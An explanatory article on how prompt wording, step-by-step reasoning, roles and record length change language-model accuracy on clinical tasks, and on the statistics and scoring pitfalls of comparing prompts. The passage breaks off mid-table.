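# How Prompt Design, Step-by-Step Reasoning and Input Length Affect Language Models on Clinical Tasks

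## What a prompt contains and how medical tasks are scored

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that generate text. Clinicians use them to draft notes, summarize records and think through diagnoses, and patients ask them about symptoms and medicines. All the text that a model receives for one answer is its prompt. A person or a piece of software supplies this text, which includes a question and sometimes instructions or a medical history.

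The same model can get a medical question right with one prompt and wrong with another. The answer may change when the prompt rewords the instruction, adds a passage from a clinical guideline, asks for step-by-step reasoning, or includes more of the patient's electronic health record (EHR), the notes, test results, diagnoses and prescriptions that build up over years. Researchers have measured these effects on exam questions, short written cases and real hospital notes, mostly with models older than the strongest ones of December 2026. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing what each prompt contained and how the answers were scored.

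### Why added text changes an answer

A language model predicts the next token from all the text before it. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines tokens as words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are close to whole words. Words in other languages split into more tokens. For example, a 12-word German title in the textbook becomes 27 tokens.

For each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything so far:

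P(next token | prompt + tokens the model has already written)

The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one, which is one reason the same prompt can give different answers on different runs.

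A sentence about kidney function can make one drug recommendation more probable and another less, and an irrelevant sentence can shift the probabilities too. The model's own output has the same kind of effect. Once it has written "kidney function is normal", that phrase influences the recommendation that follows, whether or not it is true. Asking a model to write out its steps can therefore make a correct conclusion more likely if the steps are right, but less likely if one is wrong.

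As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt does not change a model's parameters, and the model loses whatever it learned from the prompt when the conversation ends. A hospital that wants a model to apply the hospital's dosing rule has to supply that rule again for each new patient.

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, including the prompt, the answer and any reasoning it writes before answering. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared models with windows of 128,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's technical documentation page *Context windows*, the company's current models have windows of a million tokens, but accuracy falls as the token count grows. A record that fits in the window may therefore still be too long for the model to use well.

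### The parts of a prompt

Most clinical prompts use the same few parts, though few contain all of them. An instruction states the task. The prompt may also include a role ("you are an experienced cardiologist"), a few solved examples, and text from a guideline. The case or record follows, usually with a required answer format, such as a single letter or a list of drug names. A prompt with solved examples is called few-shot, and one without them is called zero-shot.

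Chat products generally put a system prompt, which the user may not see, before the user's words to set the model's role and tone. Claude's is thousands of tokens long. Two people who type the same question into two products are therefore giving the models different prompts.

Advice for clinicians tends to favor more detail. In *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest settling the task, audience and output format first. They would then replace "What are the treatment options for diabetes?" with a question that gives the patient's age, kidney function and drug intolerance and asks for treatment according to a named 2023 guideline. This is sensible, but it changes several things at once, so if the answer improved, we couldn't tell which change was responsible. Naming a guideline is also much weaker than including its text, because the model has to rely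 on what it retained from training, which may be an older edition or nothing accurate. From here on, "guideline prompt" means a prompt that contains the guideline's actual text, rules or decision tree.

### One invented case in four versions

The patient below is invented and the rule is simplified, so neither is a guide to treatment. Metformin is a common diabetes drug, and eGFR is an estimate, from a blood test, of how well the kidneys filter; lower is worse. The direct prompt reads:

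> You are assisting a primary care doctor. Should this patient start metformin today? Reply with Yes or No only.
>
> Woman, 68, type 2 diabetes. Has never taken metformin. eGFR last week: 38.

For all four versions the answer key is "No".

| Version | Text of the prompt | What changes from the direct prompt | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | As above | Nothing | Everything |
| With a guideline rule | Adds "Rule: do not start metformin if the latest eGFR is below 45." | The model receives the deciding rule | Role, question, case, answer format |
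| With a request for steps | Replaces "Reply with Yes or No only" with "Work through the case step by step, then write Yes or No on the last line." | The model writes reasoning before its answer | Role, question, case; still no rule |
| Inside a longer record | Replaces the short case with 30 pages of notes, letters and test results. They include last week's eGFR of 38, an eGFR of 71 from three years ago, and an old letter that recommends metformin | Length, distracting material, and the work of finding the latest value | Role, question, answer format, the patient's actual condition |

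The version with steps uses chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before the final answer. It follows the definitions in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, the direct prompt asks for the final answer with no explanation. The chain-of-thought prompt keeps the same task instruction and clinical text but asks for reasoning, and only the final answer is scored. The two prompts therefore differ in two ways, because the chain-of-thought prompt adds the request for reasoning and also drops the ban on explanation.

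The long record changes several things at once. A model that wrongly answers "Yes" might have used the old eGFR, followed the old letter, or lost track of the question over 30 pages, and the answer alone doesn't show which.

### Kinds of medical task

The most familiar test uses multiple-choice questions that come from medical licensing exams or imitate them. In a diagnostic vignette, the model reads a short patient case and has to name the disease, either from a list or in its own words.

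In extraction tasks, the model finds particular facts in a clinical note, such as every drug and its dose. In prediction tasks, it predicts a later event, such as whether the patient returned to hospital within 30 days. A perfect score on prediction is probably impossible, because the notes do not fully determine the future. Tasks on guideline-based treatment choice take the guideline's recommendation as the correct answer, so they measure agreement with the guideline, not whether the patient would have done well. Advice to patients is the least constrained task, because the model writes free text and many different replies could be good.

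This is only part of what health systems might want from a model. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the journal version of the study by Bedi and colleagues, lists 121 tasks that 29 clinicians helped define, including billing codes and scheduling. Published testing has been much narrower. The article cites a finding that 64% of healthcare evaluations concentrated on licensing exams and diagnosis, and that only 5% used real patient records.

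That 5% matters because a vignette is easier to work with than a real record, for reasons that have little to do with medical knowledge. Someone has already read the history, chosen the facts that bear on the question, settled any contradictions and left out the rest. The invented case above states that the patient "has never taken metformin". With a real record, the reader would have to work that out by checking years of prescriptions and finding none. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 87 tasks in nine languages, all built from real clinical text, stresses that real notes are also full of abbreviations and nonstandard wording.

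*ObGynLongBench* (2026) distinguishes an evidence-only setting, in which the question supplies the relevant facts, from a history-level setting, in which the model must work from the patient's record over time. Its 1,500 multiple-choice questions are based on the records of 976 pregnant patients. To answer them, a model must find the evidence, work out when in the pregnancy each finding belongs, and combine the findings before making a decision. Because vignettes supply the relevant facts, a high score on them is evidence only of how well a model handles that last step.

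### How an answer becomes a score

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. It suits exam questions and any task with a fixed set of options. However, it counts harmless and dangerous mistakes equally, and a useless model can score high when one answer is very common. If 95 of 100 patients survive, a model that predicts survival for everybody has 95% accuracy but identifies none of the deaths.

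Accuracy also depends on answer extraction, the step that turns a model's free text into something a program can mark. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) report that in early runs for a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, correct answers were marked wrong because they weren't in the required format. Smaller models made this error more often, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when told to be concise. The researchers rewrote their marking program to accept the option letter, the option text or both. Answer extraction can also distort comparisons between prompts, because a new instruction may raise the score only by making answers easier to mark.

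Extraction tasks usually need F1, which combines two questions. Precision is the share of the model's items that are right. Recall is the share of the true items that the model found. Suppose a note mentions 10 drugs and the model lists 8, of which 6 are really in the note:

- Precision = 6/8 = 0.75
- Recall = 6/10 = 0.60
- F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

If the task also requires the right dose, and 2 of the 6 doses are wrong, only 4 items count. For the same output, precision drops to 0.50, recall to 0.40 and F1 to 0.44. Wu and colleagues use a strict measure of this sort, counting an event only if the model recovers all its attributes. F1 gives no extra weight to the most important items, so missing a blood thinner lowers the score as much as missing a vitamin.

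Many studies score summaries and written answers by their word overlap with a reference text, usually using ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Word overlap doesn't always reflect agreement in meaning. If the reference is "patient denies chest pain", the output "patient reports chest pain" shares three of four words and scores 0.75 on ROUGE-1, even though it reverses the meaning. "No CP" scores zero, even though a doctor would read it as the same finding as the reference. BERTScore compares the meanings of words as a language model represents them, which helps with synonyms but doesn't check whether the text is medically correct.

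These differences make averages across tasks hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to reason at length before it answers), scored 92 on US licensing exam questions but 44.2 out of 100 on BRIDGE. Part of the gap surely reflects the difficulty of real clinical text. But the BRIDGE score averages accuracy, F1 and ROUGE, so it does not mean that the model got 44% of its answers right. ROUGE seldom gets near 100 even for a good answer, and the best of 95 models scored only 34.7 on summarization with a zero-shot prompt.

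The remaining option is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. It can recognize synonyms and apply a list of criteria, and it costs far less than a panel of doctors. Bedi and colleagues had three models score answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity, then compared the results with clinicians' ratings of 56 answers. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect. Agreement with the clinicians was 0.47 for the judges and 0.36 for ROUGE-L, while agreement among the clinicians themselves was 0.43. This is weak evidence that the judges are better, because the 95% interval for 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69, and on the 31 answers that were clinical notes the judges did worse than ROUGE-L, at 0.31 against 0.45.

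Other results range from very good to poor. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge that sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories matched physicians 93.1% of the time. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, which used questions about eye problems, agreement between the judge and a senior ophthalmologist had a kappa of 0.79 for accuracy but only 0.44 for completeness (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges, plausibly suggests that they do well when the criteria are explicit and refer to things visible in the text.

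Explicit criteria don't always make model judges reliable, however. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six judges on German hospital texts, with and without added rules, and found no setup that was reliable across every form of grading. Replacing the expert panel with a judge reversed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons between two texts, and the judge missed 10.2% of clinical errors. Swapping the order of the two texts changed the verdict in 17% to 34% of cases, and every judge favored model-written text over human-written text. These were open-weight models working in German, so stronger judges working in English may well do better. Still, the judges in this audit agreed least with the experts when choosing between two texts, which is also what a judge does when it compares the outputs of two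 prompts.

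## Setting up a fair comparison of two prompts

When one prompt scores higher than another, the prompt may be the reason. But the difference may also come from luck in the choice of questions, from a marking program that reads one prompt's answers better than the other's, or from somebody trying 20 prompts and reporting the best. A fair comparison rules these out in roughly this order:

1. Fix the task, the cases and the score before looking at any output.
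2. Write several equivalent wordings of each prompt.
3. Run both prompts on the same cases, with the same model and settings.
4. Count the cases on which their results differ, in each direction.
5. Read a sample of outputs to check that the marking program extracted the right answers.
6. Repeat the comparison on cases that played no part in choosing the prompts.

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports enough numbers for a reader to work through most of these steps and find problems in the study. It tested MedGemma, Google's family of medical language models, on 4,183 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. The smaller model, MedGemma-4B, has 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). MedGemma-4B answered 47.6% of the questions correctly with a direct prompt and 41.9% with a chain-of-thought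 prompt.

### Fixing the score and varying the wording

Scoring needs rules for unclear answers, such as one that names two options or stops halfway. It also helps to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. A gain of one percentage point may not justify a prompt that makes every answer ten times longer. The settings should suit both prompts, so the limit on output length has to leave room for the longer answers.

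A fair comparison needs several wordings of each prompt, because a difference between just two prompts could come from their phrasing rather than the idea being tested. If step-by-step reasoning helps, most prompts that ask for it should beat most prompts that don't.

The measured effect of a prompt's wording depends partly on how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven general-purpose models on six non-medical benchmarks, using 12 equivalent prompt wordings. On one set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across wordings when scoring was based on the probabilities it gave to the answer options. When a language model judged its written answers instead, the standard deviation in accuracy across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

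Individual answers were less stable than that average. For each benchmark, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 wordings. Across the six benchmarks, 73% of questions were graded the same under every wording. On the other 27%, at least one wording changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. These changes can cancel out in the average, so a comparison should look at each question separately.

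### Counting the disagreements

Sadanandan and Behzadan's results for the two prompts, question by question, were:

| | Chain-of-thought right | Chain-of-thought wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct right | 1,511 | 750 |
| Direct wrong | 512 | 1,410 |

The chain-of-thought prompt got 750 questions wrong that the other prompt got right, and 512 right that the other got wrong. Only these questions determine which prompt did better. The chain-of-thought prompt had a net loss of 238 out of 4,183 questions, or 5.7 percentage points.

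McNemar's test checks whether so uneven a split could be luck. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 1,262 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and we'd expect about 631 each way. With b and c for the two counts, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 238² / 1,262 ≈ 45

If two prompts are equally good, chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value as high as 45 less than once in a billion times. A variant called mid-p is a good choice when there are few disagreements. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that mid-p and the basic formula both work better than the overly cautious "exact" version included in many statistics packages.

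A confidence interval is more useful than the test, because it gives the plausible size of the effect. With n for the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(1,262 − 13.5) / 4,183 ≈ 0.84 percentage points

The 95% interval is 5.7 ± 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.0 to 7.3 points. If each prompt had been tested on its own set of 4,183 questions, the margin would have been about 2.1 points instead of 1.7. Pairing narrows the margin because some questions are hard under either prompt, and comparing results on the same questions removes that shared difficulty (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*).

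The table's totals also don't match the reported accuracies. The top row adds up to 2,261 correct answers for the direct prompt, which is 54.1%, not the reported 47.6%. The chain-of-thought column gives 48.4%, not 41.9%. The difference between the prompts is 5.7 points either way, and McNemar's test uses only the questions where they disagree, so the result stands if those counts (750 and 512) are right. But about 270 questions seem to be in the wrong cell, and the paper gives no reason. Checking the totals takes a minute and is worth doing with any published comparison.

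### How many cases a comparison needs

Many clinical prompt tests use a few hundred cases or fewer. Suppose the MedGemma test had used 200 questions, with the same rates of gain and loss. The prompts would disagree on 30.2% of questions, and the margin would be:

1.96 × √(0.302 − 0.057²) / √200 ≈ 7.6 percentage points

The interval would then run from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 13, so it is too wide to tell whether chain-of-thought prompting helped or hurt.

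Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the approximate number of cases is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (disagreement rate − difference²) / difference²

With a disagreement rate of 0.302 and a difference of 0.057, this gives about 720 questions. Detecting half that difference would take about 2,900. If the disagreement rate were only 0.10, about 230 questions would be enough to detect the original difference of 0.057. A small pilot can estimate the disagreement rate.

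These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Ten questions about one patient's record are not independent, because a model that misreads the record may get all ten wrong. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence made the standard error three times as large. The precision of a test based on patient records can therefore depend more on the number of patients than on the number of questions.

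### Checking that the program read the answers correctly

Sadanandan and Behzadan capped each output at 256 tokens. Their program took the first valid letter it found as the answer, and they counted unreadable outputs as wrong. The direct prompt requires only a one-letter output, while a chain-of-thought output has to fit both the reasoning and the answer within the cap.

One sample question describes a baby with curd-like white patches in the mouth, and the correct answer is D, candidiasis (thrush). The chain-of-thought output starts with "A) Tuberculosis", calls it rare in children, moves on to option B and reaches the output limit before it gets to D. The study scored this as a choice of A, and the paper says the model ultimately selected tuberculosis. More likely, the scoring program picked up the A from the first heading.

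This may have happened often. The chain-of-thought prompt produced the answer A on 52.3% of questions, compared with 45.9% for the direct prompt, while A was correct on only 32.2%. The sample prompt told the model to analyze each option, which invites a list starting with A. (The paper's appendix prints a different chain-of-thought prompt without that phrase, so it's unclear which one the study used.)

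Sadanandan and Behzadan do address answer extraction, reporting that their program failed to find a letter in 1.4% of direct outputs and 2.1% of chain-of-thought outputs. They argue that this gap is too small to explain a loss of 5.7 points. However, the failure rate leaves out cases where the program found the wrong letter; for example, a cut-off answer beginning with "A)" counts as a successful extraction.

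Other researchers' scores for the same model are also higher. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) reports 55.7% for MedGemma-4B on the same 4,183 questions. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) got 57.8% when they prompted the model to reason step by step and end with "Final Answer:" and a letter. They used 1,000 MedMCQA questions, after removing ones that made no sense without their options, so their set may have been easier. They also didn't test a direct prompt for comparison, so their result doesn't show that reasoning helps. Still, 57.8% is 16 points above Sadanandan and Behzadan's chain-of-thought score. Some, perhaps most, of the 5.7-point loss could come from the output limit and the marking program.

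The failure rate also varies with the model and the test. For Gemma-3 4B, a general model in the family MedGemma comes from, a pattern-matching program in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) failed to read 0.3% of answers on a general knowledge test and 6.2% on a harder science test. For a small Llama model, the failure rate reached 47.4% on one test. Some programs guess when they can't find a stated answer, which hides these failures. According to *ABCD* (2026), the standard program for the benchmark MMLU-Pro then accepts any stray letter from A to J.

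Replacing the answer-extraction program with a language model only partly solves the problem. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* that conventional extraction often underestimates models' performance, but that language models used as extractors make systematic errors of their own.

The best check is to read outputs by hand. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) did this for 500 outputs and reported that its program found no answer in 1.3% and had a false positive rate of 0.9%. When comparing prompts, it makes sense to do this check separately for each one. Outputs that end mid-sentence are a warning sign, as is a letter that appears far more often among the extracted answers than in the answer key. The usual fixes are a higher output limit, a fixed closing line, and a program that reads only that line.

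### Changing the order of the options

A model that can answer a multiple-choice question correctly should choose the same answer wherever it appears among the options. Sadanandan and Behzadan reordered the options in four ways and found that MedGemma-4B changed its answer on 59.1% of questions on average. Its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.3% when they shuffled the options randomly, and to 20.2% when they rotated them by one place.

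The score of 20.2% is below the 25% expected from blind guessing. The model may have kept choosing the same letter after the options were rotated. All its right answers would then become wrong and about a third of its wrong ones would become right by luck, for a score of about 17%. But a model that kept choosing the same answer text, wherever it moved, would also score about 17% if the marking program still used the old answer key. Both explanations predict no loss when only the wrong options are swapped, and in that test accuracy stayed at exactly 47.6%.

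Another experiment by Sadanandan and Behzadan suggests a marking fault. They ran 1,000 questions with the options in four different orders, converted the answers back to the original letters, and took a majority vote. The vote scored 49.0%. A single ordering averaged 45.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the scores of 20% to 27% they reported for reordered options. When Cocchieri and colleagues always put the correct option at D, MedGemma-4B's score dropped only from 57.8% to 52.2%. Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that the answers were "all different" across five orderings on 16.9% of questions, which is impossible because with four options at least two of the five answers must match.

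The order of the answer options probably affects MedGemma-4B, but the 59.1% figure is not reliable. The effect matters when comparing prompts because a prompt can gain points by pushing the model toward a letter that is common in the answer key. On these questions, always answering A would score 32.2%. Running both prompts on the same few orderings of the options removes most of this advantage.

### Scoring the option probabilities directly

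Another way to avoid answer extraction is to skip the written answer and choose whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as the next token. Sadanandan and Behzadan call this cloze scoring. MedGemma-4B scored 51.8% with it, 4.2 points more than with the direct prompt, and they conclude that the model has more knowledge than its written answers show. But if their question-by-question table is right, the direct prompt scored 54.1%, and cloze scoring had no advantage.

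The paper's claim that reading the probabilities "recovers 26.3 points" for the larger model, MedGemma-27B, is weaker. That figure is the difference between scores on two datasets, 64.5% on 1,000 MedMCQA questions and 38.2% on PubMedQA, where the model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. Because the datasets differ, the gap doesn't show the effect of the scoring method. The comparison needs a direct-prompt score for the 27B model on MedMCQA, which the paper doesn't report. The 38.2% is also suspiciously low, since Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the same model 77.2% on PubMedQA. This casts some doubt on the paper's separate experiment with shortened abstracts, which also used PubMedQA.

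Probability scoring can also fail without a visible error. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and then asked them to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The program compared the probabilities of five permitted numbers. With one small model, those numbers typically held about a thousand-trillionth of the total probability between them, because the model was about to answer the quoted question instead. The program rescaled these values into a normal-looking forecast, and across three such models the forecasts were no better than chance.

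Guo and colleagues suggest adding up the probabilities of all the permitted answers and treating a total below one half as a warning. Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report this total, and they recommend probability scoring or a direct prompt as the default. But Hua and colleagues found the swing from 25% to 90% using probability scoring. In this form, probability scoring also can't test chain-of-thought prompts, because the model never writes any reasoning.

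### When a model judge marks the answers

A model judge's errors can favor one prompt. Suppose each prompt produces wrong answers half the time. If the judge marks 4% of wrong answers as correct when they are short, but 10% when they come with confident reasoning, the chain-of-thought prompt scores 3 percentage points higher without being more accurate.

To check the judge's verdicts, clinicians can grade a sample of answers from each prompt without knowing which prompt produced each answer or what the judge decided. The sample should include enough answers that the judge called correct and enough that it called incorrect. For *From Small to Large* (2026), experts reviewed 25 of each, with no more than five from any one model.

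A judge's accuracy on hard cases needs its own check. Cocchieri and colleagues used one judge to match free-text answers to the original options, and it agreed with people on 95.5% of 300 random cases. A second judge handled answers that didn't clearly match any option. A medical expert reviewed 200 of the second judge's verdicts and found only 81% fully correct.

Some grading errors are easy to spot. In *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o gave 2.0 points to an exam answer worth at most 1.25, because it had graded two parts of the question together. Having a second judge mark the same answers may reveal less obvious errors. If the two judges favor different prompts, the comparison doesn't show which prompt is better.

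### Running the same prompt twice

Results can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the software should always pick the most probable token. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of finding identifying details in clinical notes, attributes this to small rounding differences that depend on the order of calculation, and to cloud services spreading requests over different hardware. One changed token early in a long answer can then change everything after it. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models in that study, didn't accept a temperature setting.

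These small differences matter most when the model is uncertain about the next token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they significantly affect tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but barely affect those with a probability near 0 or 1.

A simple way to measure random variation between runs is to run the same prompt twice and count the cases where the answers differ. If they differ on 10% of cases, much of a 12% disagreement with another prompt is probably noise.

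Averaging the scores of several answers to each question makes the overall score less variable. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, two answers per question reduce the variance of the overall score by a third, and four reduce it by half. Adding more answers can reduce it by at most two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, since this changes the model's behavior and can increase the variance between questions. If a hospital will run the model at a particular temperature, the test should use the same one.

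### Trying many prompts and reporting the best

Suppose a team tests ten equally good prompts on 200 questions. If each pair of prompts disagrees on 30% of the questions, the best of the ten will typically score about 4 percentage points above their average by luck alone. If the team tests each prompt against a standard one at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 40%.

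Statistical corrections reduce the false alarms that come from making many comparisons. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons, each needs a p-value below 0.005. Sadanandan and Behzadan used it for their prompt conditions, and the p-value for the 5.7-point loss was well below the corrected threshold. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends accounting for both the pairing of questions and the number of comparisons, and offers a single statistical model for comparing many conditions at once.

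However, a correction doesn't remove the 4 points of luck from the winner's score. The team needs new cases to do that. With 1,000 cases, it could choose the prompt on 300 and keep 700 for one final comparison, which is close to the 720 calculated above. All the cases from one patient should go into the same group. If the gain shrinks sharply on the new cases, much of it was luck. A published result deserves suspicion if the researchers don't report how many prompts they tried, or if they chose and tested the prompt on the same questions.

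### Questions the model saw in training

A case counts as new only if the model hasn't seen it either. MedMCQA draws on publicly available exam questions from 1991 to 2022 and on mock tests, according to Warner and colleagues. Google's 2025 report on MedGemma lists the test sets that the developers kept out of every stage of building the model, and MedMCQA is not among them. The model therefore probably had some exposure to MedMCQA, though this doesn't prove that it saw these particular 4,183 questions.

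Memorized test questions can still distort a comparison of two prompts. Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that memorization matters less in such comparisons because a memorized answer shouldn't change with the format, but this is only partly right. If the options are reordered, a model that memorized the text of the answer can still find it, while one that memorized "B" will be wrong if the correct option has moved. Memorized questions can also be answered correctly under every prompt, which makes a real difference between prompts look smaller. And a prompt that copies the layout of the original exam may lead the model to recall an answer that it wouldn't recall under another prompt.

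Researchers have several ways to look for this. *BenchMarker* (2026) searches the web for each question and its answer and flags questions that appear there almost word for word. *From Small to Large* gave models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. It treats success as a hint, not proof, because a model can sometimes guess the question from its options.

When Cocchieri and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini only the answer options for MedMCQA questions, it still chose correctly 41.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The model may have memorized some of the answers, but the wording of the options can also give the answer away. Either way, a high score without the question means the test measures something other than medical reasoning. For a hospital choosing a prompt, the safest test cases are unpublished ones from its own records, written up after the model's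 training ended.

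## Wording the instruction, assigning a role and adding examples

A team with test cases and scoring rules still has to write the prompt. The choices usually come in this order: state the task, define its terms, assign a role, fix the answer format, and perhaps add a few solved examples. Verhees, Huth and colleagues (2026), in *clickBrick prompt engineering*, tested most of these choices on admission notes from a German psychiatric ward. They started with a bare question and clicked on further parts like toy bricks:

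| Part | What it supplies | Example for depression |
|---|---|---|
| Task question | What to look for | "Does the patient show symptoms of depression?" |
| Role | Whom the model should answer as | "You are an experienced psychiatrist." |
| Definition | What counts as the symptom | Depression involves sad mood, low energy or drive, and loss of interest |
| Solved examples | How to judge particular sentences | "The patient displays elevated mood" counts as no depressive symptom |
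| Request for reasoning | Steps before the answer | "Think step by step!" |

Each model had to decide whether each of 12 kinds of symptom was present. Three raters had labeled 100 cases for comparison. The team ran two models on the hospital's own hardware: Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, and GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

The main score was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of patients with the symptom that the model correctly identifies and the share of patients without it that the model correctly rules out. A model that always answers "no" scores 50%. Averaged over the 12 symptoms, Llama scored 56.2% with the worst prompts, 76.4% with the bare question and 82.8% with the best prompts.

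The study's headline gain of 26.5 percentage points compares the best prompts with the worst, some of which the researchers had deliberately filled with typing errors. These error-filled prompts came last for five symptoms. The gain over the bare question, 6.3 points, is more useful to someone writing a prompt. Even that is probably a little high, because the team chose the best prompt for each symptom on the same 100 cases that it used for the score. Over half of the total gain came from three symptoms: sleep problems (23.4 points), depression (10.2) and aggression (6.9).

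Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped most. It gave the highest accuracy for seven symptoms and did not differ significantly from the best prompt for three more. A prompt with three solved examples did significantly better for aggression and self-harm, and the question alone was best for suicidality. A more elaborate prompt that asked the model to reflect on its reasoning had the lowest accuracy for three symptoms. Verhees and colleagues found no rule that would have predicted all these results. They write that much of the benefit came from discovering which promising prompts did badly, including some with added examples.

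GPT-OSS-120B was less sensitive. Its best prompts beat its worst by 12.0 points, but they beat the bare question only for depression.

The team then ran the best and worst prompts on 2,520 admissions and used the 12 yes-or-no answers to predict each patient's diagnosis at discharge. Balanced accuracy was 76.2% with Llama's best prompts and 71.9% with its worst, compared with 76.4% and 74.7% for GPT-OSS. So bad prompts also make later predictions from the extracted data less accurate, at least with Llama. This second test didn't include the bare question, so we don't know whether adding the extra parts would have improved the predictions.

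### Stating the task and defining its terms

A task statement can be short, as in the test prompt Google used for US licensing exam questions in the *MedGemma Technical Report*. The prompt introduces multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, instructs the model to work step by step, starting with a summary of the information, and ends with "Output a single option from the four options as the final answer."

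Sadanandan and Behzadan tested MedGemma-4B with and without an instruction to select the correct option and answer with just the letter. The model scored 47.6% with the instruction and 43.0% with only the question and its options. Because their marking program had problems, this gap may only mean that the instruction made answers easier for the program to read.

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested phrasing more broadly, using five small models and 200 questions from each of three collections. It presented every question in five wordings: the original, a formal version, a plain-language version, a version with a physician role, and a bare version with almost no instruction.

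No wording was best in every test. Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model, did best with the bare version on US licensing questions, scoring 48.0%. On PubMedQA's yes/no/maybe questions, it did worst with the bare version (31.0%) and best with the formal one (53.5%). Google's Gemma 2 rose from 28.0% to 47.5% on PubMedQA when plain language replaced the original wording. With 200 questions, a difference of a few points could easily be chance, but swings of about 20 points are too large to be chance. However, these models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the swings may be much smaller in the models behind commercial chat products.

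Unlike changes in phrasing, definitions give the model information it may lack. If a psychiatric note never mentions hallucinations, the patient may not have had any, or the clinician may not have asked. Verhees and colleagues counted anything the note left out as absent. The prompt has to state this convention because the model has no other source for it.

A definition can only be as clear as the clinicians' own standard, though. The three raters in Dresden agreed fairly well on aggression and suicidality (kappa of 0.73 for each) but hardly at all on self-endangerment (0.18). Both models tended to do worse on symptoms where the raters agreed less (correlations of 0.59 and 0.65). Some of the models' apparent errors are probably errors in the labels. If clinicians can't agree on what counts as a given symptom, rewording the prompt won't help much until they settle on a written definition that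 it can include.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models*, Sivarajkumar, Kelley and colleagues tested "heuristic prompts", which contain explicit rules, such as how an abbreviation typically appears in a sentence. With one of these prompts, the September 2023 version of GPT-3.5 worked out the meaning of clinical abbreviations with 96% accuracy. Heuristic prompts and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning were the most effective across the five tasks. But the abbreviation test covered only 11 abbreviations in 55 notes, too few to separate prompts that score within several points of each other.

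### Assigning a role

Guides from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourage users to give the model a role, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. The hope is that a line such as "You are an experienced dentist" will make the output more like an expert's, and therefore more accurate.

Assigning a role looks very effective in one published result. The systematic review *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, September 2026) reports that a brief expert role raised accuracy from 83.6% to 90.0% across seven leading models. The questions were about antibiotics to prevent endocarditis, a dangerous heart infection that dental work can trigger.

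The original experiment, reported by Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, tested ten models, not seven, on 28 true/false questions. Each model was run five times with the dentist line and five times without it, always with passages from the relevant guideline. The review presented the top score from each condition as a before and after, but the two scores come from different models. DeepSeek Reasoner scored 83.6% without the role, and Grok 3 beta scored 90.0% with it.

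| Model | Without role (%) | With role (%) | Change (points) |
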